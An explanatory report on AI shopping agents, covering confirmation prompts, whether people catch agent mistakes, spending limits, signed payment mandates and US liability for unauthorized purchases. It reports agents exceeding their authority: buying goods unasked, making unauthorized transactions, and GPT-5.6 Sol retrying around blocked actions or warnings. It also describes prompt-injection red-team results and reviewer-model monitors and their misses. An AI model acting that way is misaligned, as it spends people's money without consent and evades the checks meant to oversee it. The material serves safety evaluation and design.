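An agent can ask about the choice early in the task or about the payment near the end. For the Boston flight, an early question might be "Would you accept one stop to save $100?" and a late one might be "Buy this ticket for $389?"

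Early answers can save a lot of wasted work. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from each task and gave it to the agent at different points in the run. Sometimes the missing piece was the goal, and sometimes it was an input, such as which data to use. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed at least once in three attempts:

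| When the agent got the information | Goal, tasks with software tools | Input, tasks with software tools | Goal, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |

In the tasks with software tools, learning the goal late barely helped. Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none, but in the code-repair tasks even a very late answer helped. Each column covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the smaller differences may be noise.

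In a thirty-step booking, the agent should know by step 3, 10% of the way through, where the person is going and whether they would accept a flight with a stop. It can ask for a date of birth later, since it doesn't need one until step 20. A late answer would do less harm in a booking than in these tests, because the agent can go back and choose another flight any time before it pays.

By default, the models Gulati and colleagues tested tended to ask too late or not at all. In office tasks with missing information, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of runs, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked in 100 runs. Newer models may do better.

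An early question can also prevent mistakes that wouldn't show on the order page. In Li and colleagues' laptop test, GPT-5.6 Sol could have asked "Which matters more to you, weight or battery life?" instead of favoring whichever came first in the request.

However, an early question can't cover things that haven't happened yet. The agent may type the wrong date, the airline may add a fee, or a planted instruction may change the delivery address. Only a late question lets the person check the actual order and total. For an expensive, irreversible purchase, both questions are usually worth asking. For a cheap one, a good early answer may lower the chance of a mistake enough that the agent can skip the late question.

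Early questions are also useful when an offer may disappear. Before searching, the agent can ask, "If I find a nonstop flight for under $350 with a bag included, should I buy it immediately?" If the person says yes, they have consented to a specific kind of purchase, and the agent doesn't have to wait for an answer while the last seats sell.

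## How a confirmation works, and whether people catch mistakes

A confirmation stops a wrong purchase only if four things go right:

1. The agent recognizes that it is about to do something consequential, and stops.
2. It shows the person what it is about to do.
3. The person notices the mistake and says no.
4. The agent does what the person decided, and nothing else.

In ordinary tests, leading agents now ask before nearly every payment, so people's attention is probably the weakest of the four. The flight example in the previous section assumed that people notice 70% of mistakes when the agent asks, but half is probably a better guess. When 1,053 paid testers supervised a coding agent, only 143 (14%) stopped a clearly dangerous command. A plane ticket is easier to check than a line of code, so the guess for flights is higher than 14%.

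### Whether the agent asks

Before adding safeguards to Operator, OpenAI gave it 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users and found 13 errors. A person could have fixed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order.

OpenAI then trained Operator to ask before actions like these. On 607 tasks covering 20 kinds of risky action, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. That is so close to 92% that the estimate may assume people catch every mistake they are asked about. Operator still failed to ask in about one case in twelve, which fits with it buying eggs for Geoffrey Fowler without asking a few weeks later.

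OpenAI published similar figures in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), this time with payments listed separately:

| System | Asked when it should have, in general | Asked before payments |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% | Not listed separately |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91% | 100% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 91% | 99% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 94% | 100% |

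The general rate has barely changed, although OpenAI thinks flaws in the test made ChatGPT agent's 91% too low. The rates for payments are excellent, but OpenAI doesn't say how many payments it tested.

Harder tests give worse results. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI put its models in realistic workplace software and made the tasks deliberately treacherous, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of written instructions on when the agent must stop and ask. This table shows how often the models made transactions nobody had authorized:

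| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

In the three older models, most of the caution came from the written policy. OpenAI supplies this policy by default, but developers who build on its models can change it, so another company's shopping agent could run on the same model as ChatGPT and ask for confirmation much less often.

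Letting the model alone decide when to ask is also risky, because a planted instruction could change its decision. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks of this kind. The company estimated that an attacker with 15 tries at a scenario would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Ordinary software, rather than the AI model, can trigger some confirmations. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks before it uses each new website, based on the site's address. Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, released in October 2025, used a separate safety service to check each proposed action before it happened. Google doesn't seem to have published how often its agents ask when they should.

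Agents can also ask for confirmation too often. OpenAI counted unnecessary confirmations as failures in its tests of *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, after seeing them in an earlier model. This check matters because an agent that asked before every click would score 100% on recognizing payments.

### What the products require

The main products differ most in whether they let an agent pay at all.

| Product | Needs the person's approval | Refused, or left to the person |
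|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Purchases, emails and other high-impact actions | Refuses bank transfers; on some sensitive sites, works only while the person watches |
| ChatGPT Work | Purchases, submitting forms, changing settings | Leaves typing passwords to the person |
| dots with ChatGPT Wallet | Every purchase | The agent never sees the real card number |
| Claude in Chrome | Visiting financial sites, entering sensitive information, granting authorizations | Refuses purchases, new accounts and permanent deletions |

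The rules for ChatGPT agent come from its system card and OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*. The rules for ChatGPT Work come from Learn Prompting's *ChatGPT Can Book and Browse While Signed In As You*. Google's auto browse also needs approval for sensitive actions.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, is the strictest about payments. Users of its browser agent can approve every action, let an automatic check review them, or skip approvals entirely. The automatic check is the default in the newer version of the side panel, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* bars Claude from buying anything in any of these modes, so it could do most of the Boston flight booking, but the person would have to press "Pay". Anthropic is also previewing a cloud agent, Claude Duet, that needs approval before certain actions, according to EconoTimes'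 *Anthropic’s Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026).

Refusals aren't completely reliable either. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent refused high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers 89% of the time, while a version of Operator had refused them 98% of the time.

Handing a step back to the user protects them less than it seems to. OpenAI said in *Introducing Operator* that users would take over the browser to enter passwords and card details, and that Operator wouldn't record what they typed. ChatGPT Work does the same for passwords, but keeps the user signed in for later tasks. If the shop has a saved card, the agent can pay without anyone typing a number, as Operator did when it bought Fowler's eggs.

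Requiring people to watch the agent has a similar weakness. ChatGPT agent pauses if the person leaves the page or becomes inactive, but someone can keep the page open without reading it.

The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in MIT's AI Agent Index notes that the agent needs approval to check out, but can sometimes carry on if a user doesn't respond to its request for feedback. Carrying on is reasonable when the question is about seat preferences, but an agent should always treat silence as a refusal when it asks to make a payment.

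Many smaller products may not pause at all. Decodo, a company that sells web-access services, reviewed dozens of agents and found documentation of both a working checkout and a pause before it for only three, all from Amazon or OpenAI. This is weak evidence, because Decodo's opinion piece in The Next Web doesn't name them and an agent may pause without its maker documenting it.

### What the person sees

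OpenAI published two of Operator's confirmation prompts as examples. In one, the agent has selected all the emails under a label and asks whether to delete them. The prompt doesn't include the number of emails, so the person has to look at the screenshot beside it, which shows two selected, and decide whether that is right.

A prompt for a purchase should let the person check the order without doing that kind of detective work. For the Boston flight, it could contain the following:

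| What to show | Example | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Nonstop, Boston to Seattle, Friday, March 12, one checked bag | Wrong date, missing bag |
| Seller | The airline's name and web address | Counterfeit site, unknown reseller |
| Total price | $389, including taxes and the $40 bag | A fee the agent overlooked |
| Terms | No refund after 24 hours | A ticket the person can't cancel |
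| Departures from the request | None; the agent declined a seat and insurance | A substitute or an unwanted extra |

The last row is the most useful and the hardest to get right. In AARP's trial, Operator did this well when it reported that the ice cream was out of stock and asked about a different brand of hot dogs. But an agent can report only the differences from the request that it has noticed. If it has misread "nonstop" as "any flight", it will probably write that the order matches the request. Showing the person's original words next to the order would help, because the person would see "nonstop" beside "1 stop".

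The confirmation should show the price and terms from the shop's own order data, because an agent's summary can be wrong, as Operator's total for the eggs was.

The agent should also ask separately before it submits any personal details to an unfamiliar site, and it should list the data it would send.

A confirmation screen that listed every fare rule would be complete, but hardly anyone would read it. It seems best to put departures and the total at the top and leave the rest a click away.

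### Whether the person notices

The most direct evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask its users before running most commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a study reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command.

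Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

People would probably check their own purchases better than these figures suggest. The testers worked in a test environment, where a disaster would not have harmed them. Shell commands are also hard to read, while most people know which day they want to fly. On the other hand, the commands were obviously dangerous, and many wrong purchases are much harder to spot. Anthropic also used the study to justify replacing most of these prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result.

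Usage data show that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe and a careful user would approve them too. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, though part of the difference may be that plans involve more matters of taste.

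Many users also automate their approvals:

- 62% have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at some point.
- 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.
- New users let Claude act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and the share rises to over 40% after about 750 sessions.

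*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, attributes the rise to growing trust, but adds that some users may instead be changing a default they never liked. Shoppers might behave differently, since they would see far fewer prompts than programmers do.

Research on security warnings helps explain why attention fades. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at repeated warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling. People seem to stop fully looking at a familiar warning, even if they intend to be careful.

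People don't ignore every warning. Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), analyzed more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users clicked through a tenth to a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing. For warnings about insecure connections, they clicked through 70% in Chrome and a third in Firefox. The two browsers had different users and somewhat different warnings, so design may not explain the whole gap.

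A further problem is that an agent asking for confirmation has already recommended the purchase. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor a simulated flight with or without a computer that was usually right. Those with the computer did worse. They missed events it did not flag, and some followed its advice even when reliable instruments showed it was wrong.

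People supervising AI agents make similar mistakes. In Yan's simulated day of errands, participants personally approved 133 actions they had never asked for. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working with an agent on six everyday tasks, including booking flights and making card payments. People could correct the agent's plan, its actions, or both. This arrangement worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary, but plausible-looking plans easily misled them about how far to trust the agent.

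*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's system of the same name, the best-known research system for supervising web agents. The person and the agent edit a plan together, the person can take over the browser at any time, and the agent asks for approval before actions that might be irreversible. Developers mark some kinds of action as always or never needing approval, and a model classifies the rest.

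In a test with questions that often required browsing, Magentic-UI answered 30.3% correctly on its own and 51.9% with help from a simulated user who had extra information about the task. It asked for help in only 10% of tasks, so a few well-chosen questions can help a lot. But the simulated user was a language model, which doesn't get bored and approve requests out of habit as a person might. Microsoft's study with real people had only 12 participants and mainly looked at how they used the interface, so neither study shows how often people would catch a wrong order.

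Nobody seems to have directly measured how often people catch an agent's mistakes when asked to confirm a purchase. The closest evidence on shopping comes from the dark-pattern studies, where people doing their own shopping fell for more than half of the pre-ticked or slipped-in extras. A reasonable guess is therefore that people catch half of the mistakes visible on the prompt, but someone who approves several orders a day could easily catch only 20%.

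When people pay little attention to confirmations, the case for asking weakens much more for cheap items than for expensive ones. Under the asking rule in the previous section, if 1% of purchases are wrong and people notice only 13.6% of errors, the loss at which asking breaks even rises from $36 to about $184. At that rate of noticing errors, asking about the $400 fare, which has a 3% chance of error, would still save $1.63 on average and cost $0.25. If people noticed only 5% of errors, it would save an average of $0.60.

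### Whether the agent follows the decision

Someone may approve a $389 ticket just as the fare changes to $429. If the agent presses "Pay" anyway, it pays a price the person never agreed to. It could also pay twice because the page was slow, or treat approval of the flight as approval of a $30 seat.

Anthropic has seen AI systems read too much into an approval. It uses a second model to review Claude Code's actions. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that this reviewer had let through, it found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change isn't permission to overwrite the project's history.

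A refusal can also fail to stop an agent. OpenAI tested this by starting runs just after an automatic reviewer had blocked an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, usually by retrying nearly the same action, while GPT-6 Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error, Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and an agent might be more likely to obey a direct "no" from the user than an error message. But a shopping agent that behaved the same way could buy a $379 ticket after the user rejected one for $389.

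The safest approach is for each approval to cover only one order, with a fixed seller, item and maximum total, and for ordinary software to enforce these limits. If any of them changes, the agent has to ask again. Signed records, covered in the next section, are one way to do this.

### Multiplying the stages

The share of wrong purchases that a confirmation stops is roughly the product of the four stages. If an agent asks in 90% of the cases where it should, and the person notices half of the errors, they stop 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of them, even if nothing else goes wrong. This table adds the other two stages, with guesses for most of the values:

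| Situation | Agent asks | Error is visible | Person notices | Agent obeys | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple example | 90% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 45% |
| Current agent, ordinary prompt | 99% | 80% | 50% | 99% | 39% |
| The same, with a tired person | 99% | 80% | 14% | 99% | 11% |
| The same, with a good prompt and an attentive person | 99% | 95% | 70% | 99% | 65% |

In the second row, an agent that always asked would raise the total only from 39% to 40%. If the person noticed 75% of visible errors instead of 50%, the total would rise from 39% to 59%. Developers whose agents already ask before nearly every payment should therefore work mostly on improving the confirmation prompt.

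By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's estimate of a 90% reduction in Operator's serious errors looks optimistic. Operator made five serious errors in 100 tasks before OpenAI added safeguards, so a 90% reduction would leave 0.5. If Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time and people noticed half of the errors they were asked to confirm, 2.7 would remain.

Multiplying like this assumes that the stages fail independently, which isn't quite true. A misunderstanding or a planted instruction can affect both the purchase and the agent's description of it, so the errors that are hardest to prevent may also be the hardest to notice. Blatant errors, such as a ticket to the wrong city, are probably easier than average to catch at every stage.

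### Remedies that researchers have tested

The fall from 17% to 5% over Anthropic's sessions suggests that people check better when they have seen fewer prompts, although the testers may also have been tired by the end. Cutting prompts isn't enough, since the group with fewer prompts in Yan's experiment stopped less overreach. The remaining prompts also need to be about the right actions.

**Drawing attention to what matters.** In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues got people used to a dialog box in which one field never contained anything useful, then put critical information in that field. People who saw versions that briefly blocked them from continuing and directed them to the field were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as people who saw an ordinary dialog. A purchase prompt could point out any difference between the order and the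 request in the same way, for instance by making the person tap "1 stop" before they can approve. Anderson and colleagues also found that people kept looking at warnings for longer if the warnings changed their appearance.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that slowed people down, such as having them decide before they saw an AI's advice. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explanations did. People also liked the most effective designs least, so a shop or agent company has little incentive to use them. Such designs might be acceptable for a $400 ticket, where the prompt could ask the person to pick the travel date again.

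In Anthropic's experiment, a second model reviewed the agent's actions and blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. A quick check errs on the side of blocking, then a slower one reasons about whatever the quick check flagged. The reviewer sees what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a bad action. It also doesn't see the web pages the agent has read, where an attacker might have planted instructions. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

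The reviewer did slightly worse on real cases. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had overstepped, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 overstepping actions, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Results from actual use also favor the reviewer. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the reviewer. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

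The reviewer's value against planted instructions is harder to judge. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, made 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models protected by the reviewer, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves. With OpenAI's similar reviewer, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.8% of the time, down from 19% without it.

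For purchases, a reviewer could compare the final order with the request and catch a wrong date, a missing bag or a total over the limit. It couldn't consent to spending the person's money or detect that their friend has just canceled the trip, so the person should still approve expensive orders after the reviewer has checked them.

It is uncertain how many mistakes a person would catch that the reviewer misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only six dangerous commands that the reviewer had missed, so using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People will probably catch more of the reviewer's misses when they are buying something for themselves, because they know things the reviewer doesn't. But if the reviewer removes most of the errors first, almost every order people see will be correct, and they may check even less carefully.

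## Spending limits, signed mandates and who bears the loss

If a card has a $400 limit, the bank will decline a $429 charge, even if the agent is confident and the user is too tired to check. The limit is enforced outside the model, so a planted instruction can't override it. But it won't stop the agent from booking a Saturday flight instead of a Friday one if the fare is under $400. A mandate, a digitally signed record of what a person has authorized an agent to buy and within what limits, lets a shop check more than the price. Neither a spending limit nor a mandate shows whether the agent understood the request. In the United States, the buyer will probably bear the loss from a misunderstanding, because the buyer gave the agent access.

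### Cards with their own limits

When a shop charges a card, it sends the card's issuer a request with the card number, the amount and codes that identify the shop and its line of business. The issuer approves or declines it within seconds. Some banks and card services let customers create extra card numbers with an expiry date and limits on the amount, the shop and the number of uses. The issuer's software checks these restrictions each time the number is charged.

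For the Boston flight, the person could create a number that works once, only at the chosen airline, for up to $400 and until midnight. These would be the results:

| What the agent tries to buy | Result |
|---|---|
| The right ticket, at $389 | Approved |
| The same ticket after the fare rises to $429 | Declined |
| A $389 ticket on a counterfeit site | Declined |
| The same ticket a second time | Declined |
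| A $389 ticket for the wrong Friday | Approved |
| A $389 ticket with insurance instead of a bag | Approved |

The issuer approves the last two because the request usually doesn't list the items being bought. For the same reason, a card that works only at a large marketplace still lets the agent buy almost anything there.

A card with a $15 limit would have stopped Operator's $31.43 egg order only if the agent couldn't use the other cards saved in Fowler's delivery accounts. Anyone who gives an agent a limited card should therefore remove other saved cards from the accounts it uses.

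Tight limits can also block legitimate purchases. An airline may charge separately for the ticket and the bag, and a single-use card number would pay for the ticket but be declined for the bag. A weekly or monthly limit suits groceries better. For a single purchase, the safest limit is the total the person has approved, because a $400 limit on a $389 order leaves room for an extra $11 charge.

### What a mandate contains

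The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules for how agents, shops and payment companies exchange mandates. Google launched it in September 2025 with support from more than 60 companies, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that version 0.2 followed on April 28, 2026. Google also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards, and the group will now review it.

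AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and with which card, and goes to the companies that handle the money. The first version of AP2 had intent, cart and payment mandates, and some articles still use those names.

Mandates rely on digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but anyone with the matching public key can check. If someone alters a mandate after it is signed, the check fails.

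### Buying the flight with the person present

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out both kinds of purchase in detail. If the person is there to approve the Boston flight, it goes roughly like this:

1. The agent puts together an order with the airline for the nonstop flight on March 12 with one checked bag, at $389.
2. The airline signs a record of the order, which signals that it will honor it.
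3. The agent asks the person's wallet service which cards are available and picks one.
4. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to an approval screen.
5. The person reads the order and approves it, for example with a fingerprint. The screen then signs both mandates.
6. The wallet service checks the payment mandate and issues a token, a substitute for the card number that is good for this purchase.
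7. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the airline, whose software compares the mandate with the current order and requests payment.
8. The airline's payment processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to this order. The airline and the processor then send back signed receipts.

AP2 doesn't allow a language model to run the approval screen. The checks in steps 6 to 8 must also use ordinary software, even if the shop or wallet service otherwise uses AI. These rules let a model choose the flight but prevent it from approving its own payment.

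Both mandates contain a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents of the airline's signed order. Changing the fare from $389 to $429, or the date from March 12 to March 13, produces a different hash. If the fare rises after the person approves, the airline can honor the old order or refuse the mandate. It can't use the old approval to charge the new fare, so the agent has to bring the person a new order to approve.

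Once the person approves a purchase, AP2 allows the company that supplies the agent to sign for them with its own key. This is weaker evidence of approval than a signature from a key on the person's phone, especially in a dispute between the person and that company. AP2 also allows the same company to run the approval screen and the wallet.

### Buying it later, under standing conditions

Suppose instead that the fare is $450 today, and the person wants the agent to buy the ticket if the fare drops below $400. Google gives the similar example of buying scarce event tickets the moment they go on sale.

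The agent first shows the person its interpretation of what to buy. The person approves this on the same kind of screen, which signs two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate can list the allowed shops and acceptable items, and the payment mandate can set the budget and allowed cards. Both include the agent's public key so that another agent can't use them. They should expire as soon as the task allows.

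When the fare falls to $389, the agent orders the ticket and the airline signs the order. The agent then uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for this exact order and sends them with the open mandates. The wallet service checks the payment against the person's budget, and the airline checks the order against the allowed shops and items.

If the fare drops again to $379 before payment, the airline can reject the first order and the agent can sign a new one without asking anyone. If it rises to $429, the wallet service has to refuse. The airline or the wallet service can also ask the person to come back and approve the final order, which is useful if the original request was vague.

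The budget goes to the payment companies rather than the shop, which is sensible because an airline that knew the person would pay $400 might not offer $379. The check on items is strict. In AP2's example, a person wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and some socks, so an order with both pairs of shoes fails. A flight order would also fail if the airline added unrequested travel insurance and listed it as a separate item.

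The longer a standing permission lasts, though, the more time an attacker who took over the agent would have to use it. The sample mandate in the AP2 documentation, for a $199 pair of sneakers, lasts one hour, but one that waits for a fare to drop might have to last for weeks. To prevent repeat orders, the agent is not supposed to reuse an open mandate under AP2 unless the shop or payment company has rejected the previous attempt. But AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker, so it would be safer if the wallet service also refused a second use.

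### What the checks miss

The specification defines only two limits for a checkout mandate, one on shops and one on items, which are identified by product code. It has no standard limit for "nonstop", "refundable" or "near the old town". Developers can add new limits, but until they do, the agent has to turn the request into a list of acceptable flights. If the agent misreads "nonstop" and lists flights with a stop, the person may sign the wrong list, and every later check will pass.

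Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, argues similarly in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." In Wagman's example, an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family vacation books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. Every payment is authorized, and every seller delivers what the agent ordered.

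Wagman wants mandates to include the person's priorities, the trade-offs they would accept and instructions such as to ask before buying anything nonrefundable. That instruction would be easy to enforce if shops labeled refundable fares consistently. Priorities are much harder to enforce. A program can check that a hotel costs under $200, but to check that it was the best compromise between price and location, it would need to know what else was available.

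### Who approves the final amount

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, the system behind Instant Checkout, took a simpler approach. The buyer clicked "Buy" and confirmed the order, shipping and payment details, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s ‘Instant Checkout’ Lets Users Shop Via ChatGPT*. The shop then received a payment token that worked only at that shop and had a maximum amount and an expiry date.

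Visa and Mastercard are building their own systems for agents. Fortune (2026) reports that Visa expects people to approve most agent purchases at first, through a notification. Mastercard has developed a framework with Google, called Verifiable Intent, that is designed to work with AP2. Here is how they compare on whether a person approves the final amount:

| System | Does a person approve the final amount? |
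|---|---|
| AP2, person present | Yes |
| AP2, person absent | No, only the limits in advance |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol, in Instant Checkout | Yes |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Yes, for every purchase |
| Visa | Usually, at first |
| Mastercard, with AP2 | Depends on which AP2 mode the purchase uses |

ChatGPT Wallet currently requires the person to approve each purchase by reviewing the items and total, picking a card and passing a security check such as Face ID (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). But OpenAI wants agents to have more control eventually. Wagman thinks the approval requirement won't last and shouldn't, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase only makes checkout faster.

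That seems right for dish soap but wrong for a $400 nonrefundable fare, where asking is worthwhile even if people notice few of the mistakes. An agent that searches for an hour and then asks one question still saves the person far more than a few clicks.

### When nobody checks the rule at checkout

Suppose someone tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. Luitel (2026) uses this example in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, which Fortune republished in August, to show that every company's records can be accurate and still not settle the dispute. The retailer has an order from the person's account, the payment service has a charge, and only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy.

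This can happen if the person connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier and the access token the agent received then still permits checkout. The retailer receives a valid token but not the rule about this shirt, so it fills the order.

Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, proposes turning the person's instruction into a structured, signed rule that accompanies the task. The person would approve the rule, and the retailer would check it before completing the sale. A reference number would link each company's records, and the provider would keep the person's original words so that an investigator could see whether the rule misstated them.

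AP2 already does part of this by requiring shops to check the checkout mandate before completing an order. A shop that follows AP2 should therefore reject a purchase without a mandate. But Luitel points out that AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone retrieves it.

A bigger problem is that an agent can often pay without AP2. Mandates wouldn't have stopped Operator from buying the eggs with a saved card unless Instacart had required a mandate. Because ChatGPT Wallet works with shops' existing checkouts, a shop may have no way to compare the order with what the person approved.

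Banks, too, may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. Bankers discussed this problem at a November conference, which PYMNTS covered in *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

The AI AGENT Act, which US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would help somewhat. It would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, and would direct NIST, the US standards agency, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority. Luitel notes that the bill wouldn't expressly require records that link up across companies. NIST's draft paper from February starts with agents inside organizations and leaves agents from outside, such as a customer's shopping agent, for later.

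### Unauthorized payments under US law

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that an agent can't be legally responsible for a bad purchase under current US law, so a person or a company has to bear the loss. Who bears it depends largely on whether the payment counts as unauthorized.

Regulation E is the main rule for debit cards and bank transfers. If a thief uses a stolen card, a customer who reports the theft within two business days of learning of it loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for a later report, and customers who ignore a statement for more than 60 days can lose more. But a payment generally isn't unauthorized if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it. The official commentary applies this even when that person, such as a relative or coworker, goes beyond what the customer allowed. The customer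 stays liable until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission.

The Truth in Lending Act caps a cardholder's losses from unauthorized credit card use at $50. The cap doesn't apply if the person using the card had "apparent authority", meaning the cardholder's conduct made it reasonable for others to think that person had permission. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company had let a pilot use its card to buy fuel for certain flights. The pilot charged about $89,000 of fuel for other flights, and a federal appeals court held the company responsible.

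An agent with a saved card is in much the same position as that pilot. Instacart received an order from Fowler's own account and had no way to know that Fowler had asked Operator only to look. Both laws also treat a payment as unauthorized only if the customer received no benefit from it, and Fowler received the eggs.

Arguing that these rules apply to people, not software, might not help a buyer, because a court could then treat the agent as the buyer's tool and the purchase as the buyer's own. Buyers have a better argument when an attacker plants an instruction for the agent, because the attacker never had permission. Regulation E's commentary also treats a transfer as unauthorized when a criminal gets the card or login through fraud. But in a prompt injection, the attacker may only get the agent to use the card or login, without ever obtaining either.

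US credit card customers can generally dispute a billing error, including a wrong amount or undelivered goods, within 60 days of the statement. OpenAI says its wallet preserves existing card protections for eligible disputes. A dispute over a ticket for the wrong Friday probably isn't eligible if the airline supplied the ticket that the agent ordered.

| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss in the US |
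|---|---|
| A thief uses the card number | The bank or shop, apart from up to $50 if the buyer reports it promptly |
| The shop charges too much or doesn't deliver | The shop, if the buyer paid by credit card and disputes it in time |
| The agent ignores its instructions | The buyer |
| The buyer approves a wrong order | The buyer |
| A planted instruction redirects the purchase | Unclear |

### Banks' new terms

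On November 24, 2026, Wells Fargo added a section on AI agents to its online banking agreement, which covers about 70 million customers. According to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), the bank treats anything an agent submits as authorized by the customer "without further verification", even if a prompt injection tricked the agent. Customers must also tell the bank when they withdraw an agent's access and keep proof that they told it. Citi has added similar terms, and Bank of America and JPMorgan have told customers that they are responsible for what agents do with their logins.

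For personal accounts, much of this restates Regulation E's rule about people the customer has given a login. The part about prompt injection may go further than the law allows. Federal law doesn't let a bank use a contract to take away a customer's Regulation E rights, and Wells Fargo's terms apply only "subject to applicable law". Business accounts don't have those rights, so a small business that gives an agent its banking login takes a much larger risk.

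In December, California began examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Financial lawyers also expect lawsuits, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. Until courts rule, it is unclear how far rules written for relatives and coworkers apply to software.

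### Contracts made by software

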